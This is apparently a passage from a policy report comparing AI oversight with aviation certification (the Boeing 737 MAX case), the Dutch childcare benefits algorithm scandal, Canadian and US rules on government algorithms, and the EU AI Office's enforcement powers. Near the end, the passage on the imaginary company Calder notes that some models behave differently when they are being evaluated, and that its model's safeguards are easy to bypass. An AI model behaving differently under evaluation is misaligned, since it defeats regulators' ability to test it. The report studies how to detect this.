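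In November the FAA ordered airlines to give pilots instructions for handling the problem, without mentioning MCAS by name. An internal FAA analysis predicted 15 more fatal crashes over the life of the fleet if nobody fixed the software. The agency let the aircraft keep flying and relied on pilots to cope while Boeing worked on a fix. In February 2019, the FAA office that oversaw Boeing drafted a review of its own certification of MCAS. The draft found no breach of the rules, which is some evidence for having a separate investigator.

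On 10 March 2019, an Ethiopian Airlines 737 MAX crashed six minutes after take-off from Addis Ababa, killing 157 people and bringing the death toll from the two MAX crashes to 346. MCAS had again acted on false readings from one sensor.

China was the first to ground the aircraft, on 11 March, because of the similarities between the crashes. Indonesia did the same that day, while the FAA told other regulators that it had no data to justify any action. By the end of 12 March, Singapore, Australia, Malaysia, Britain, France and Germany had acted, and EASA had suspended flights of the aircraft across the EU. The FAA announced that evening that it still saw "no basis to order grounding the aircraft". Canada grounded it on 13 March, and the FAA did so a few hours later.

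The FAA and the other regulators disagreed partly about the burden of proof. The FAA wanted data showing that the aircraft was unsafe, whereas others thought two similar crashes in five months were enough to stop flights until someone showed that it was safe. The FAA's own prediction of 15 crashes makes its position difficult to defend. The FAA changed its mind partly because of evidence from Boeing. On the morning of 13 March, Boeing showed FAA officials how closely the two flight paths matched and described a part from the wreckage indicating that the wing flaps had been in the position that allows MCAS to activate. New satellite data also suggested that the crashes were similar.

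The worldwide grounding lasted 20 months, according to NBC Bay Area. EASA did its own review and cleared the aircraft in January 2021, two months after the FAA.

### What the inquiries concluded

The official inquiries agree on more of the facts than their conclusions suggest. The Special Committee found that Boeing and the FAA had followed the certification process, called the system effective, and warned against dismantling delegation. It was asked to review the process, not to investigate the crashes or evaluate the aircraft's design. In their report, the House committee's Democratic staff accepted that the aircraft may have complied with the rules, but took this as evidence that the rules themselves were defective. They also accused the FAA of regulatory capture, citing cases in which its managers had overruled their own engineers in Boeing's favour. Republicans on the committee called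 the report "partisan", according to Airline Weekly's *737 MAX Accidents 'Horrific Culmination' of Boeing, FAA Missteps, House Says*.

The Transportation Department's Office of Inspector General (DOT OIG) reached a conclusion between those two in February 2021. It found that the FAA and Boeing had followed the established process, but that weaknesses in it had led to a "significant misunderstanding" of MCAS. The FAA did not fully understand Boeing's safety assessments until after the first crash, and Boeing's designees were not independent enough. DOT OIG made 14 recommendations, and the FAA accepted all of them.

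Boeing and the FAA did most of what the rules required, but that is probably weak evidence that the rules could catch a dangerous design. HSToday reports that the inspector general later found the FAA's response in the months between the crashes broadly consistent with its own risk procedures. Those procedures allowed an aircraft with a known and potentially fatal fault to keep carrying passengers.

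In these inquiries, Congress, the inspector general and foreign regulators all examined the FAA's work, with access to different information. The House committee obtained about 600,000 pages of records and heard from numerous whistleblowers. Senate Commerce Committee investigators concluded that FAA leaders may have obstructed the inspector general's review. They also found that, during the work to return the MAX to service, Boeing had improperly influenced simulator tests of how quickly pilots react to an MCAS failure.

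Earlier warnings had not been enough. In 2014, more than two years before the FAA certified the MAX, an NTSB investigation of a battery fire on Boeing's 787 found inadequate testing, flawed assumptions and weak FAA oversight.

### Delegation after the reforms

Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act in December 2020. The law still lets the FAA delegate certification work to manufacturers' employees, but it is meant to get information to the agency. Manufacturers must tell the FAA about any system that can change an aircraft's flight path without a command from the crew, including how that system might fail. The FAA must check a manufacturer's assumptions about how pilots will react before it delegates findings on critical design features. It must also approve each manufacturer's employee who represents the agency, and managers who put improper pressure on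 these employees can be fined.

The act also set a two-year deadline after which the FAA could not certify airliners without a modern crew alerting system, which the 737 lacks. When Boeing was about to miss the deadline for two more MAX models, Congress exempted them in return for other safety improvements.

Boeing kept its general authorisation to do certification work for the FAA, but in 2019 it lost the power to issue airworthiness certificates for new MAX aircraft, and in 2022 it lost the same power for the 787. FAA inspectors did the final checks and issued the certificates instead. In January 2024 a panel blew out of the side of a nearly new MAX in flight. The FAA responded by capping production at 38 aircraft a month, as Aero Corner's *FAA Will Let Boeing Resume Certifying Its Own 737 MAX and 787* recounts. The NTSB later blamed Boeing's training and supervision of factory workers,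 and found that ineffective FAA oversight had contributed.

The FAA puts far more pressure on a manufacturer by limiting production or withholding certificates than by fining it. In 2015, Boeing settled a series of enforcement cases for $12 million, with up to $24 million more due if it broke the agreement. Boeing made more than $80 billion in gross profits over roughly the period of the violations.

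The FAA renewed Boeing's general authorisation for three years from June 2025. That September it began letting Boeing issue airworthiness certificates for some aircraft of two models, with the company and the agency issuing them in alternate weeks. In February 2026, the head of the FAA wanted more work done before letting Boeing issue all the certificates, according to Lee (2026). In July the FAA (2026) announced that Boeing could do so again for both models, because eight months of data showed similar quality findings whether Boeing or the FAA did the checks.

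Having FAA and Boeing inspectors alternate weeks was a sensible way to test delegation, since both groups saw aircraft from the same factories at about the same time. But Boeing's staff knew that the FAA was comparing them, and the test checked whether finished aircraft matched an approved design. MCAS was part of the approved design. A good result is therefore weak evidence that Boeing would now tell the FAA about a dangerous feature in a new design.

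### Reporting mistakes without punishment

Aviation regulators also learn about problems from people who report their own mistakes. In 1974 an airliner hit a mountain near Washington after its crew misunderstood an approach instruction. Another airline's crew had nearly done the same thing six weeks earlier, but only that airline's pilots had heard about it. In 1976 the FAA set up a confidential reporting system and had NASA run it, so that pilots would not have to confess to the agency that could suspend their licences. NASA removes the names from reports and circulates warnings. The FAA generally waives penalties for unintentional violations if the person reports within ten days. These protections do not cover crimes or accidents.

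In 2001 Denmark changed its law to protect aviation staff who reported incidents, and reports from air traffic controllers rose from about 15 a year to more than 900. This is strong evidence that protection makes people report more. It is harder to tell whether more reporting makes flying safer, because serious accidents are too rare in a small country to show a trend. In the United States, deaths per passenger fell by 95% in the 20 years before 2018, according to FAA figures quoted by the Senate Commerce Committee, but aircraft, training and warning systems also improved over that period. The case for reporting rests mostly on individual hazards that someone found and fixed. These are reasonable evidence that reporting helps, but they don't show by how much.

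Voluntary reports also cannot show how common a problem is, since nobody knows how many people stayed silent. A regulator's promise does not protect employees from their own company. In a 2016 Boeing survey, 39% of the designees who responded had felt undue pressure, and 29% worried about the consequences of reporting it. The FAA had a similar problem. In a 2020 draft survey of its safety staff, 49% of respondents thought that safety concerns would not be addressed, and 34% named fear of retribution as a reason colleagues did not report them.

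### What would be hard to copy

Certifying the MAX took five years, even though it was a new version of an aircraft that had been in service for half a century. AI companies release new models every few months, so a review that long would often outlast the product. Examining only what has changed would be quicker, but MCAS shows that a seemingly modest software change can make the rest of a system dangerous. The DOT inspector general's audit page still lists as open its recommendation to update the FAA's rule on changed aircraft.

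Crashes are also public and leave wreckage and flight recorders. Foreign governments could see the similarity between the two MAX flights without Boeing's permission. Harm from AI is often less visible, so an independent investigator would need a legal right to the developer's records, and the developer would have to keep them. Incident reporting by AI companies would help only with failures that the companies recognise as failures.

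Finally, aviation has a measurable failure rate. In 2017, airlines carried 4.1 billion passengers internationally, with 12.2 deaths per billion, or about 50 in total. Against that record, two crashes of a new model within five months were clearly abnormal, and regulators could justify grounding it before they knew the exact cause. AI has no agreed count of serious failures or total uses, so a regulator would have more trouble showing that one AI model was unusually dangerous.

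## The Dutch childcare benefits scandal and oversight of government algorithms

From 2013 to 2019, the Dutch tax authority used an algorithm to help choose which childcare benefit claims to check. Over roughly the same period, it wrongly treated tens of thousands of parents as fraudsters and made many of them repay everything they had received. The cabinet resigned over the scandal in January 2021. Unlike in the 737 MAX crashes, the harm was spread across thousands of private households, and the organisation at fault belonged to the same state that was supposed to oversee it.

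Dutch parents who work or study can claim part of the cost of registered childcare, from a third for the richest families to 96% for the poorest. The state pays in advance and works out the correct amount later, so a mistake in an application can leave parents owing money. Paying before checking also attracts fraud. In one notorious case, a criminal group brought people from Bulgaria to register at Dutch addresses, claimed benefits in their names, and sent them home with a little cash. The case strengthened a political campaign against benefit fraud that had begun around 2011.

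### How the model scored parents

The tax authority called its algorithm the risk classification model. The fullest description is in Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens' *De verwerking van de nationaliteit van aanvragers van kinderopvangtoeslag*, the July 2020 report of an investigation by the Dutch data protection authority (AP). The model worked in four steps:

1. Staff gave it past applications that officials had judged correct or incorrect, along with a few dozen indicators for each, such as the distance between the family's home and the daycare centre.
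2. The model calculated which combinations of indicators best separated the two groups, and produced a scorecard that gave points for each indicator.
3. Every month, it used the scorecard to give each new or changed application a risk score between 0 and 1.
4. In principle, staff checked every application that scored above 0.8, and then the next highest if they had time.

One of the indicators was whether the applicant was a Dutch citizen. Not being a citizen raised the score, though never enough on its own to trigger a check. The tax authority said it had used this indicator since 2013, and the AP could confirm its use from documents for March 2016 to October 2018. The tax authority then dropped the indicator because it no longer helped predict errors.

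The AP found that the model treated dual nationals as Dutch, although the privacy professionals' association IAPP and others have written that it also used second nationality. The tax authority kept records of second nationalities, however, and used nationality when looking for organised fraud. Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) describes a fraud alert about 120 to 150 people with Ghanaian nationality that led to an investigation of all 6,047 Ghanaian applicants.

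The AP concluded that the citizenship indicator was unlawful and discriminatory. A foreigner's right to the benefit depends on living in the country lawfully, which many non-citizens do, and the model had no indicator for lawful residence. Removing the citizenship field would not have solved the problem entirely. In *Brief van de staatssecretaris van Financiën* (2022), the finance ministry (Ministerie van Financiën) told parliament that a second indicator was also linked to nationality: the age of a person's citizen service number, which showed how long they had been in the Netherlands. The people selected were disproportionately single, poor and without Dutch nationality.

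The training data had another problem. According to Ministerie van Financiën's *Kamerbrief inzake Voorstel van het lid Alkaya (SP)* (2021), an earlier letter to parliament, staff first trained the model partly on cases from the forerunner of a fraud blacklist. About half the people on the later blacklist were also on a list of people whose applications officials always checked. The results of those checks became new training examples. If officials were stricter with some groups, the model would have learned to send more people from those groups for checks.

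### From a high score to a debt

A high score delayed payment of the new amount while an official reviewed the application, usually after asking the parent for documents. The score did not by itself cancel anyone's benefit. The official could not see why the model had selected the case, and parents who asked what was wrong often got no answer.

Until October 2019, the tax authority applied the law on an all-or-nothing basis. If a document was missing, or if a parent had not paid a small part of their own share of the costs, officials could cancel the whole benefit and reclaim it. If a poor family had childcare costs of €10,000, of which the state paid €9,600, failing to pay part of the remaining €400 could leave the family owing €9,600. A rich family with the same costs would have owed about €3,300, because its benefit was smaller.

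Amnesty International reports that the tax authority assumed parents labelled as fraudsters had acted deliberately or with gross negligence if they owed more than €3,000. That made them ineligible for a personal payment plan. DutchNews.nl's *Childcare benefit victims criticise slow pace of redress* (2024) describes a couple who had to repay €1,500 a month, more than the mother earned. Penalties grew from €30,000 to €170,000, and the authorities took the couple's two daughters into care. Courts removed 3,104 children from families affected by the scandal, but this figure does not show how many would have stayed at home without the scandal.

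European data protection law did little to help these parents. It gives people a right to meaningful information about an algorithm's logic when a decision is fully automated. As Amnesty points out, the tax authority automatically approved low-scoring applications, so those applicants had this right. Parents with high scores did not, because an official made the decision in their cases.

### How much of the harm came from the algorithm?

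The benefits agency, which has since separated from the tax authority, tried to answer part of this question in *Resultaten van het onderzoek naar de gevolgen van de handmatige behandeling* (2024). The model had selected almost 93,000 applications, about 26,000 for childcare benefit and the rest for housing benefit. Officials reduced or stopped the benefit in 60 to 70% of cases. About 5,500 of the roughly 80,000 people involved were recognised victims of the childcare scandal. The government had already compensated 19,000 parents by mid-2021, so the model had selected at most about three in ten victims.

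The agency then compared 1,200 of the model's cases with 1,200 chosen in other ways, for example because the benefit was large. It found no sign that officials had treated the model's cases more harshly. In childcare cases where the parent had not fully answered a request for documents, officials sent a reminder to 71 of 221 parents selected by the model and 14 of 197 in the comparison group. The agency's own staff reviewed the files, although two outside professors checked the method. The comparison group for housing benefit was unsuitable, and the study did not assess whether the model's selections were correct.

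The study still supports a fairly clear division of blame. Harsh rules, and officials who applied them rigidly, turned small mistakes into ruinous debts, no matter how the tax authority had found the parent. The algorithm influenced who faced those rules and put more of the burden on poor people and foreigners. Under milder rules, a high score would mostly have meant delay and paperwork. If the authority had kept the same rules but checked parents at random, a similar number of families might have been ruined, but there would have been less discrimination.

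The model's influence was somewhat wider than these figures suggest. In December 2021 the ministry told parliament that investigators of organised childcare fraud had not used the model. In April 2022, after questions from journalists, it admitted that staff had attached risk scores to cases that could lead to such investigations.

### What the overseers did

Parents could appeal to the administrative courts, but few did. The 93,000 selected applications led to about 3,700 formal objections and 334 appeals. Judges accepted the tax authority's reading of the law. The Council of State, the highest administrative court, kept approving the all-or-nothing approach even after its effects were known, according to DutchNews.nl's *Childcare benefit report slams failings which ruined lives* (2024). It changed its position in October 2019 and apologised in 2021.

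Dutch courts were more effective when they examined a whole system. Civil society groups challenged SyRI, a separate welfare fraud algorithm whose indicators the government had kept secret, and in 2020 a court struck it down because it was too opaque. An individual parent's appeal was about one family's paperwork, so the judge had little reason to examine how the tax authority had chosen that family.

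The National Ombudsman investigated the treatment of 232 families and reported in August 2017 that it had been disproportionately harsh. The ombudsman could recommend changes but not order them. Several advisory bodies had also warned in 2016 and 2017 that the benefits system could quickly push people into serious debt. The tax authority kept applying the all-or-nothing rule for another two years.

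The AP received its first tip about nationality in April 2017. It asked the tax authority, which replied in July that it had no data on the second nationality of Dutch applicants and did not use nationality to select people for extra checks. The head of the benefits department admitted in April 2019 that this answer was wrong or incomplete. That month the AP visited the department, questioned staff, demanded documents and looked at its computer systems. The AP had the legal power to find out what the model did, but it took two years to use that power fully.

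Businesses were among those who raised the alarm. DutchNews.nl (2019), citing RTL Nieuws and the newspaper Trouw, reports that a childminding agency in Eindhoven had noticed a tax official keeping records on parents with dual nationality. Half the parents at a daycare centre in Almere had lost their benefit, almost all of them people with foreign backgrounds. A single parent could not have seen this pattern. Fire-alarm oversight of algorithms works only if someone sees many cases at once, as the daycare centre happened to do.

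Journalists and a few members of parliament kept pressing the government, and in July 2020 parliament appointed a committee to question those involved. Its December report, *Unprecedented Injustice*, led to the cabinet's resignation the next month. The resignation had limited practical effect, since an election was due in March and Prime Minister Mark Rutte went on to lead the next cabinet.

The AP did not fine the finance ministry until December 2021, when it imposed a €2.75 million fine over the use of nationality. In April 2022 it fined the ministry another €3.7 million over the blacklist, which contained 270,000 people, according to DutchNews.nl's *Tax office fined €3.7m for breaking privacy law with fraud suspect blacklist* (2022). The publicity probably mattered more than the fines. Andre Walter of the law firm Pinsent Masons questioned whether such fines mean much, because taxpayers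 provide the money and it returns to the general budget.

A second, more powerful parliamentary inquiry heard witnesses under oath in 2023. The Dutch House of Representatives' *Blind voor mens en recht* (2024), the inquiry's report, blamed all three branches of government, including parliament. It found that members of parliament had passed bad laws, failed to repair them and, along with journalists, pushed for tougher action against fraud. The committee warned that the same thing could happen again. Among other reforms, it proposed increasing the AP's budget and moving the top administrative court out of the Council of State, which also advises the government on new laws.

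### The algorithm register and the Court of Audit

After the scandal, the Dutch government set up a public algorithm register, which opened in December 2022. Government organisations use it to list their algorithms and describe each one's purpose and risks. Since 2023, a department of the Dutch Data Protection Authority (AP) has coordinated the work of the regulators concerned with algorithms, though this does not give the AP the other regulators' powers. The department also publishes regular reports on the risks of algorithms.

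The Netherlands Court of Audit, which examines government spending and performance, drew up basic requirements for algorithms with government organisations' help and tested nine algorithms against them. Its *Audit of 9 government algorithms finds 6 do not meet basic requirements* (2022) reports that six failed. The three that passed included systems for matching traffic fines to vehicle registrations and for deciding whether drivers were medically fit. The police had not checked for bias in a system that predicted where crime would happen. The office responsible for identity data could not independently verify that its algorithm judged passport photographs correctly. Six of the nine organisations did not know which of their staff had access to the algorithm and its data.

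The minister for digitisation promised immediate action, but the Court of Audit found the responses of the police and the migration service "particularly worrying". It could not force either to change. It also pointed out that switching off an algorithm has drawbacks. When the Social Insurance Bank stopped using one to assess applications for care budgets, staff had more manual work and received fewer warnings of possible misuse.

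Two years later the auditors asked 70 government organisations about their use of AI. The Netherlands Court of Audit's *AI deployed chiefly to increase efficiency of internal processes* (2024) gives these results:

- The organisations were using or had used 433 AI systems. Of these, 120 were in regular use, 167 were experiments, and the organisations had ended 141.
- Only 5% of the 433 were in the register.
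- For more than half, the organisations had not weighed the benefits against the risks.
- For 35% of the systems in use, they did not know whether the system was performing as expected.

The 5% figure makes compliance look somewhat worse than it was, because the register does not have to include every system. But only about 22 of the 433 systems were registered. Even if all 22 had been in regular use, the register would have covered fewer than one in five regularly used systems.

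The Court of Audit also found that organisations have an incentive to describe a system as low-risk, because high-risk systems must meet extra requirements under EU law. Its vice-president, Ewout Irrgang, wanted some outside control over these classifications.

In its annual report for 2023, the AP said that "very little has changed" since the parliamentary inquiry and criticised the student finance agency for using a discriminatory algorithm to look for fraud (DutchNews.nl, *Government still using discriminatory algorithms to collect data*, 2024). In August 2025 the cabinet acknowledged that too little progress had still been made on registration and that this weakened oversight of high-risk uses (Privacy-Web, *Kamerbrief met kabinetsreactie op rapportage AI en algoritmerisico's Nederland*, 2025).

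### Canada's scored impact assessment

Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making, which the Treasury Board issued in 2019, is meant to catch problems before a department starts using an algorithm. It is an internal government policy, not a law, and covers federal systems that make or help to make administrative decisions. Before using such a system, a department must complete a questionnaire called the Algorithmic Impact Assessment and publish the result.

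Some of the questions measure risk. A system gets more points if its decisions affect vulnerable people, if its reasoning is hard to explain, or if its effects are hard to reverse. Other questions measure safeguards, such as consultation, tests for bias and a way to appeal. If a department earns at least 80% of the points available for safeguards, the tool takes 15% off its risk score. The final score, as a share of the maximum, determines the system's level. In the 2019 version, the levels carried these duties, among others:

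| Level | Score | Who makes the final decision | Expert review | Approval needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| I | 0–25% | May be the system | None | None |
| II | 26–50% | May be the system | At least one form of review | None |
| III | 51–75% | A person | At least one form of review | Head of the department |
| IV | 76–100% | A person | At least two reviews, or publication in a peer-reviewed journal | Treasury Board |

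A department that scored childcare claims as the Dutch did might earn 58% of the possible risk points, because its clients are vulnerable, the stakes are high, and the model uses personal data. That would put the system at Level III. If the department also earned 80% of the points for safeguards, its score would fall to 58 × 0.85 = 49.3%, and the system would drop to Level II. With 79% for safeguards, it would get no reduction. At Level II, the directive would no longer require a person to make the final decision or the head of the department to approve the system.

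Rewarding safeguards is sensible, but the department fills in the questionnaire itself, and a small change in its answers can remove important duties. This creates the same incentive that the Dutch auditors found.

The requirement for a human decision would not have helped Dutch parents much, because officials already made the final decision in every case the model selected. Expert review might have done more, because a reviewer who saw the list of indicators would probably have questioned the use of citizenship.

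The limited evidence on compliance is not encouraging. In 2024 Joanna Redden of Western University published a list of 303 automated tools that Canadian federal bodies had used or tested. By then the government had published fewer than 20 impact assessments. Many of the tools did not need one because they predated the directive or did not help make decisions about people, so the gap does not measure how many departments broke the rules. In November 2025 the government launched a broader register that listed more than 400 AI systems.

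### US inventories and high-impact uses

In the United States, the White House's Office of Management and Budget sets the rules for how federal agencies use AI. Its April 2025 memorandum, M-25-21, replaced one issued under President Biden. The new memorandum is meant to speed up the use of AI, but keeps much of the earlier structure for managing risks. Each agency must appoint a chief AI officer and publish an inventory of its AI uses every year. The inventory leaves out the intelligence agencies, and the Defense Department does not have to list its individual uses.

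The memorandum has no scoring system. It calls a use "high-impact" if the AI's output is a principal basis for a decision with a legal, material, binding or significant effect on people's rights or safety. Agencies had a year to apply seven minimum practices to these uses:

- test the system before deployment;
- complete an impact assessment;
- monitor its performance and effects;
- train the people who operate it;
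- provide human oversight;
- give affected people a way to seek a review or appeal;
- ask users and the public for feedback.

An agency that cannot comply must stop using the system. However, its chief AI officer can waive a practice after deciding in writing that following it would increase the overall risk or seriously obstruct important work. The agency must report waivers to OMB and publish a summary. Chief AI officers are also responsible for promoting AI in their agencies, so the person granting a waiver has an interest in the system's use.

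A model like the Dutch one might not meet the definition. An agency could argue that the score was the basis for checking an application and that the official's review was the basis for the decision. On that reading, the minimum practices might not apply to a system that sent thousands of people into a harsh process.

The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, found in December 2023 that 20 agencies had listed about 1,200 current and planned uses of AI in their inventories, but that only five had given complete information about each use. Agencies compiled those inventories before M-25-21, under a similar duty dating from 2020. In 2025 GAO found that the number of reported uses at 11 agencies had risen from 571 in 2023 to 1,110 in 2024. Part of the increase may come from better reporting, which is a general problem with using inventories to track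 growth.

### Do self-reported registers change anything?

The organisations that fill in a register can leave systems out, describe them vaguely or understate their risks, and they are least likely to be open about systems that would embarrass them. Mark and Morison (2025), in *Governing AI Decision-Making*, cite the Dutch 5% figure, Britain's sparsely filled register and an OECD study of public registers of algorithms, which found that most public bodies fail to provide "meaningful transparency". A person who has lost a benefit also needs to know what happened in their own case, and a general description of the system does not explain that.

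The AP says in *AI Algorithmic Risks Report Netherlands Summer 2024* (2024) that public registration is the basis for transparency and oversight. The Court of Audit's work gives this some support. Because a register existed, its auditors could compare it with their own survey and show that registration was failing. Auditors, journalists and lawyers can also use a register to find out which systems to ask about, and a missing or false entry is evidence against the organisation responsible.

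Both arguments seem right, and together they suggest that a register is worth having mainly where somebody independent checks it. The AP did not officially establish that the childcare model used nationality until July 2020, seven years after the model came into use. An honest public entry in 2013 could have given parents' lawyers grounds to claim discrimination much earlier. But the tax authority gave the AP a wrong answer in 2017, so it might well have published a wrong entry too. The AP confirmed that the model used nationality by obtaining the scorecards.

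## The European Union's AI Office

In 2024 the European Union adopted the AI Act, the world's first comprehensive law on AI. It covers government algorithms like the Dutch one as well as the frontier models that AI companies sell. National authorities supervise most AI products. The European Commission, the EU's executive, supervises general-purpose models through its AI Office, and since 2 August 2026 has been able to fine the companies that make them. The Commission can give orders directly to companies, whereas the IAEA and ICAO have to work through governments.

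The Act applies to any company that puts AI on the EU market, wherever the company is based. It doesn't apply to AI systems that serve only military, defence or national security purposes. *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up copy of the current text by the law firm Osborne Clarke, includes a definition stating that any reference to the AI Office means the Commission. The office is therefore part of the Commission, unlike EASA, which is a separate agency.

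### Who supervises what

The Act has different rules for models, which are what training produces, and systems, which are what people use, such as a chatbot or a program that sorts job applications. A system may run on a general-purpose model made by another company. The AI Office supervises the models. Each member state must appoint a market surveillance authority to check systems, and the European Data Protection Supervisor checks the ones that EU institutions use.

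In July 2026 an amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, gave the AI Office responsibility for some systems too. CADE's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation enters into force* reports that the office has sole oversight of a system when the same provider developed both the system and the model it runs on. The office also supervises AI in the very large online platforms and search engines that the Commission designates under the Digital Services Act (DSA), the EU's law on online services. According to Digital Policy Alert, these powers took effect on 2 August.

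The AI Office therefore supervises both OpenAI's models and ChatGPT. If a Spanish company builds a recruitment tool on one of those models, the AI Office supervises the model and the Spanish authority supervises the tool. A single supervisor for a company's model and product should find it easier to trace a fault between them. That advantage is lost when different companies make the model and the product, which is also when it is hardest to tell which company is responsible for a fault.

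Three bodies advise on enforcement, and none of them can give orders to a company:

- The AI Board consists of representatives of the member states, who compare how they apply the Act.
- The Scientific Panel has 60 independent experts. It can send the AI Office a formal alert about a model, which is one of the grounds for testing it.
- The Advisory Forum brings together companies and civil society. Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, a publication of the non-profit Future of Life Institute, reports that in November the forum elected one co-chair from a digital rights group and another from a Portuguese AI company.

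### What the Omnibus postponed

The Act's strictest rules for systems apply to "high-risk" uses, such as scoring exams, sorting CVs, assessing credit, and controlling safety equipment in a transport network. They were due to start in August 2026 for a list of sensitive uses and in August 2027 for AI built into products that already have their own EU safety rules. The Omnibus postponed these dates to December 2027 and August 2028. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) explains that the technical standards were late and many member states had been slow to set up their authorities, which made compliance harder for companies than expected. The European Parliament's *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence* (2026) records 423 votes for the change, 57 against and 174 abstentions.

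The main dates are now as follows:

| Date | What begins |
|---|---|
| February 2025 | Bans on eight practices, including social scoring |
| 2 August 2025 | Duties for providers of new general-purpose models |
| 2 August 2026 | The Commission's power to enforce those duties; rules on labelling chatbots and deepfakes |
| December 2026 | Ban on AI that generates intimate images without consent or child sexual abuse material |
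| 2 August 2027 | Duties for general-purpose models that were on the market before August 2025 |
| 2 December 2027 | High-risk rules for the listed uses |
| 2 August 2028 | High-risk rules for AI built into regulated products |

The Dutch childcare model would probably count as high-risk because it affected access to a public benefit. If a government introduced a similar model today, the Act's main requirements for it would not apply for another year. From December 2027, some users of high-risk systems will also have to assess the systems' effects on fundamental rights before using them, and send the results to the market surveillance authority. Canada's departments complete a comparable assessment but don't submit it to an outside regulator.

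### When a model poses a systemic risk

Every provider of a general-purpose model must document it, give information to companies that build on it, adopt a copyright policy, and publish a summary of the content used in training. Further duties apply to models with "systemic risk". A model legally qualifies if its capabilities match or exceed those of the most advanced models. Because capabilities are hard to measure, the Act presumes that a model qualifies if its training took more than 10²⁵ computing operations.

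A provider must notify the Commission within two weeks after its model crosses this threshold, or after learning that it will. The provider can argue that its model is an exception. The Commission can also designate a model that used less computation, for example after an alert from the Scientific Panel.

The threshold is a tenth of the one Belfield proposed for notifying governments about training runs. By the same arithmetic, about 3,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips could reach it in three months. That is a small run for the leading companies, so the rule covers models well behind the frontier. It will cover more as computing gets cheaper, unless the Commission uses its power to change the threshold. Like any training threshold, it can also miss a model that relies on computation used when answering. The Commission could designate such a model, but only after the AI Office had noticed it.

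According to the law firm Wilson Sonsini, the extra duties require a provider to evaluate the model, assess and reduce its systemic risks, keep it secure, and track and report serious incidents. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) lists the main risks as chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear incidents, loss of control, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, and threats to fundamental rights.

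The Act's reporting duty is narrower than aviation's, where pilots' reports are useful largely because they cover near misses. The Act defines a serious incident as a malfunction that leads to actual harm, such as a death, damage to property, a violation of fundamental rights, or an irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, so a near miss does not clearly count.

### What companies get for signing the Code of Practice

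The Act states these duties in general terms. The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in 2025, explains in more detail how a company can meet them. It has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. The safety and security chapter applies only to models with systemic risk. Under it, companies write down how they will assess and limit the risks, and report to the AI Office on each model.

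The Code is soft law, so no company has to sign it. Signatories can use it to demonstrate compliance, while other companies must do so another way. Christoph (2026), in *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*, writes that the Commission has promised signatories more trust and told other companies to expect more requests for information, and more detailed ones. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Mistral AI and OpenAI had signed by May 2026. Meta was the best-known company that had not.

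Asking fewer questions of companies that sign the Code is a reasonable way for a small regulator like the AI Office to get their cooperation, but it means relying on a promise. The signatories include the developers of some of the most capable models, where a mistake would matter most. The reports they send under the Code reduce the office's reliance on that promise only if somebody there has time to check them.

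### An imaginary investigation

Calder, an imaginary American company with an annual worldwide turnover of €8 billion, sells access to a frontier model in the EU. A former employee uses the AI Office's whistleblower tool to report that Calder cut short its tests of whether the model can carry out cyberattacks.

The office would probably start by talking to Calder. In *The Commissions' enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*, the European Commission calls "technical compliance dialogues" its "first tool of choice" and says it may use its formal powers when the dialogues are not enough. Those powers are meant to escalate, and Christoph describes them in order.

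The office can demand technical documents, reports on the model, and other evidence of compliance. If Calder refuses or gives misleading answers, the Commission can fine it for that alone. Boeing had no duty to tell the FAA about its alarming simulator test. Such a demand could have forced it to disclose the result, but only if someone at the FAA had known enough to ask.

**Evaluation.** If the documents do not settle the matter, or if the Scientific Panel raises an alert, the office can test the model itself or appoint outside experts to do it. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), in force since 10 August, requires the Commission to specify what access it wants and by when. The regulation lets the Commission ask for source code, the model's weights, and the same access that Calder's employees have. The Commission can also ask to inspect and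 change the system's state while using it.

The regulation also lets the Commission make Calder turn off logging, so that the company can't see how the testers are using the model or interfere with the test. Some models behave differently under evaluation. Turning off logging doesn't prevent this, but access to the weights and the system's internal state might help testers detect it.

Before appointing an outside expert, the Commission must consider the expert's ties to AI companies, including contracts from at least the previous 12 months. Calder can object if it thinks the expert lacks the necessary independence or skills.

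**Corrective measures.** Suppose the tests show that the model can break into poorly defended networks and that Calder's safeguards are easy to bypass. The Commission can tell Calder to comply with its duties and reduce the risk. Before doing so, it may hold a "structured dialogue", in which Calder can offer commitments, such as repeating the tests and restricting who can use the model's hacking abilities. The Commission can make these commitments legally binding and close the case, but it can reopen the case if Calder breaks them or turns out to have supplied misleading information.

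In the most serious cases, the Commission can require Calder to restrict the model's availability in the EU, withdraw it or recall it. Calder could carry out the order quickly because the model runs on servers it controls. If Calder had published the weights, it could stop distributing them but could not retrieve copies people had already downloaded.

If there is an urgent risk of serious damage, the Commission can impose interim measures before formal proceedings begin, including keeping a model off the market. It needs only preliminary evidence of an infringement. This gives the AI Office some ability to prevent harm, even though the Act does not require companies to get approval before releasing a model.

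The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For Calder, which has a turnover of €8 billion, the maximum is €240 million. The €15 million figure sets the maximum only for companies with a turnover below €500 million. The EU AI Act Newsletter notes that the 3% limit also covers failures to comply with requests for information or evaluation, so a company cannot reduce its maximum fine by hiding evidence.

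Before fining Calder, the Commission must send the company its preliminary findings and allow at least 21 days for a written reply of up to 50 pages, plus annexes. Calder can see the documents that the findings mention, with other companies' secrets removed. A small number of its outside lawyers and experts can normally see the unredacted file, except for the authorities' internal papers, but they can't share it with Calder. The company can challenge a fine at the Court of Justice of the EU, which can cancel, reduce or increase it.

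The Commission has five years after a violation ends to impose a fine. Steps such as a request for information restart this period, but the total cannot exceed ten years, not counting time spent in court. Companies replace their models so often that even a much shorter case could outlast the model involved. Interim measures and binding commitments may therefore matter more for safety than fines, which mainly give companies a reason to behave better next time.

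The possible fine is at least large enough to get a company's attention. Calder's maximum is roughly twenty times what Boeing paid in its 2015 settlement with the FAA, though Boeing was far larger. Christoph calculates that Alphabet, Google's parent company, could face a fine of more than €9 billion. The EU's maximum fines are higher under its data protection law (4%) and the DSA (6%).

### The first requests for information

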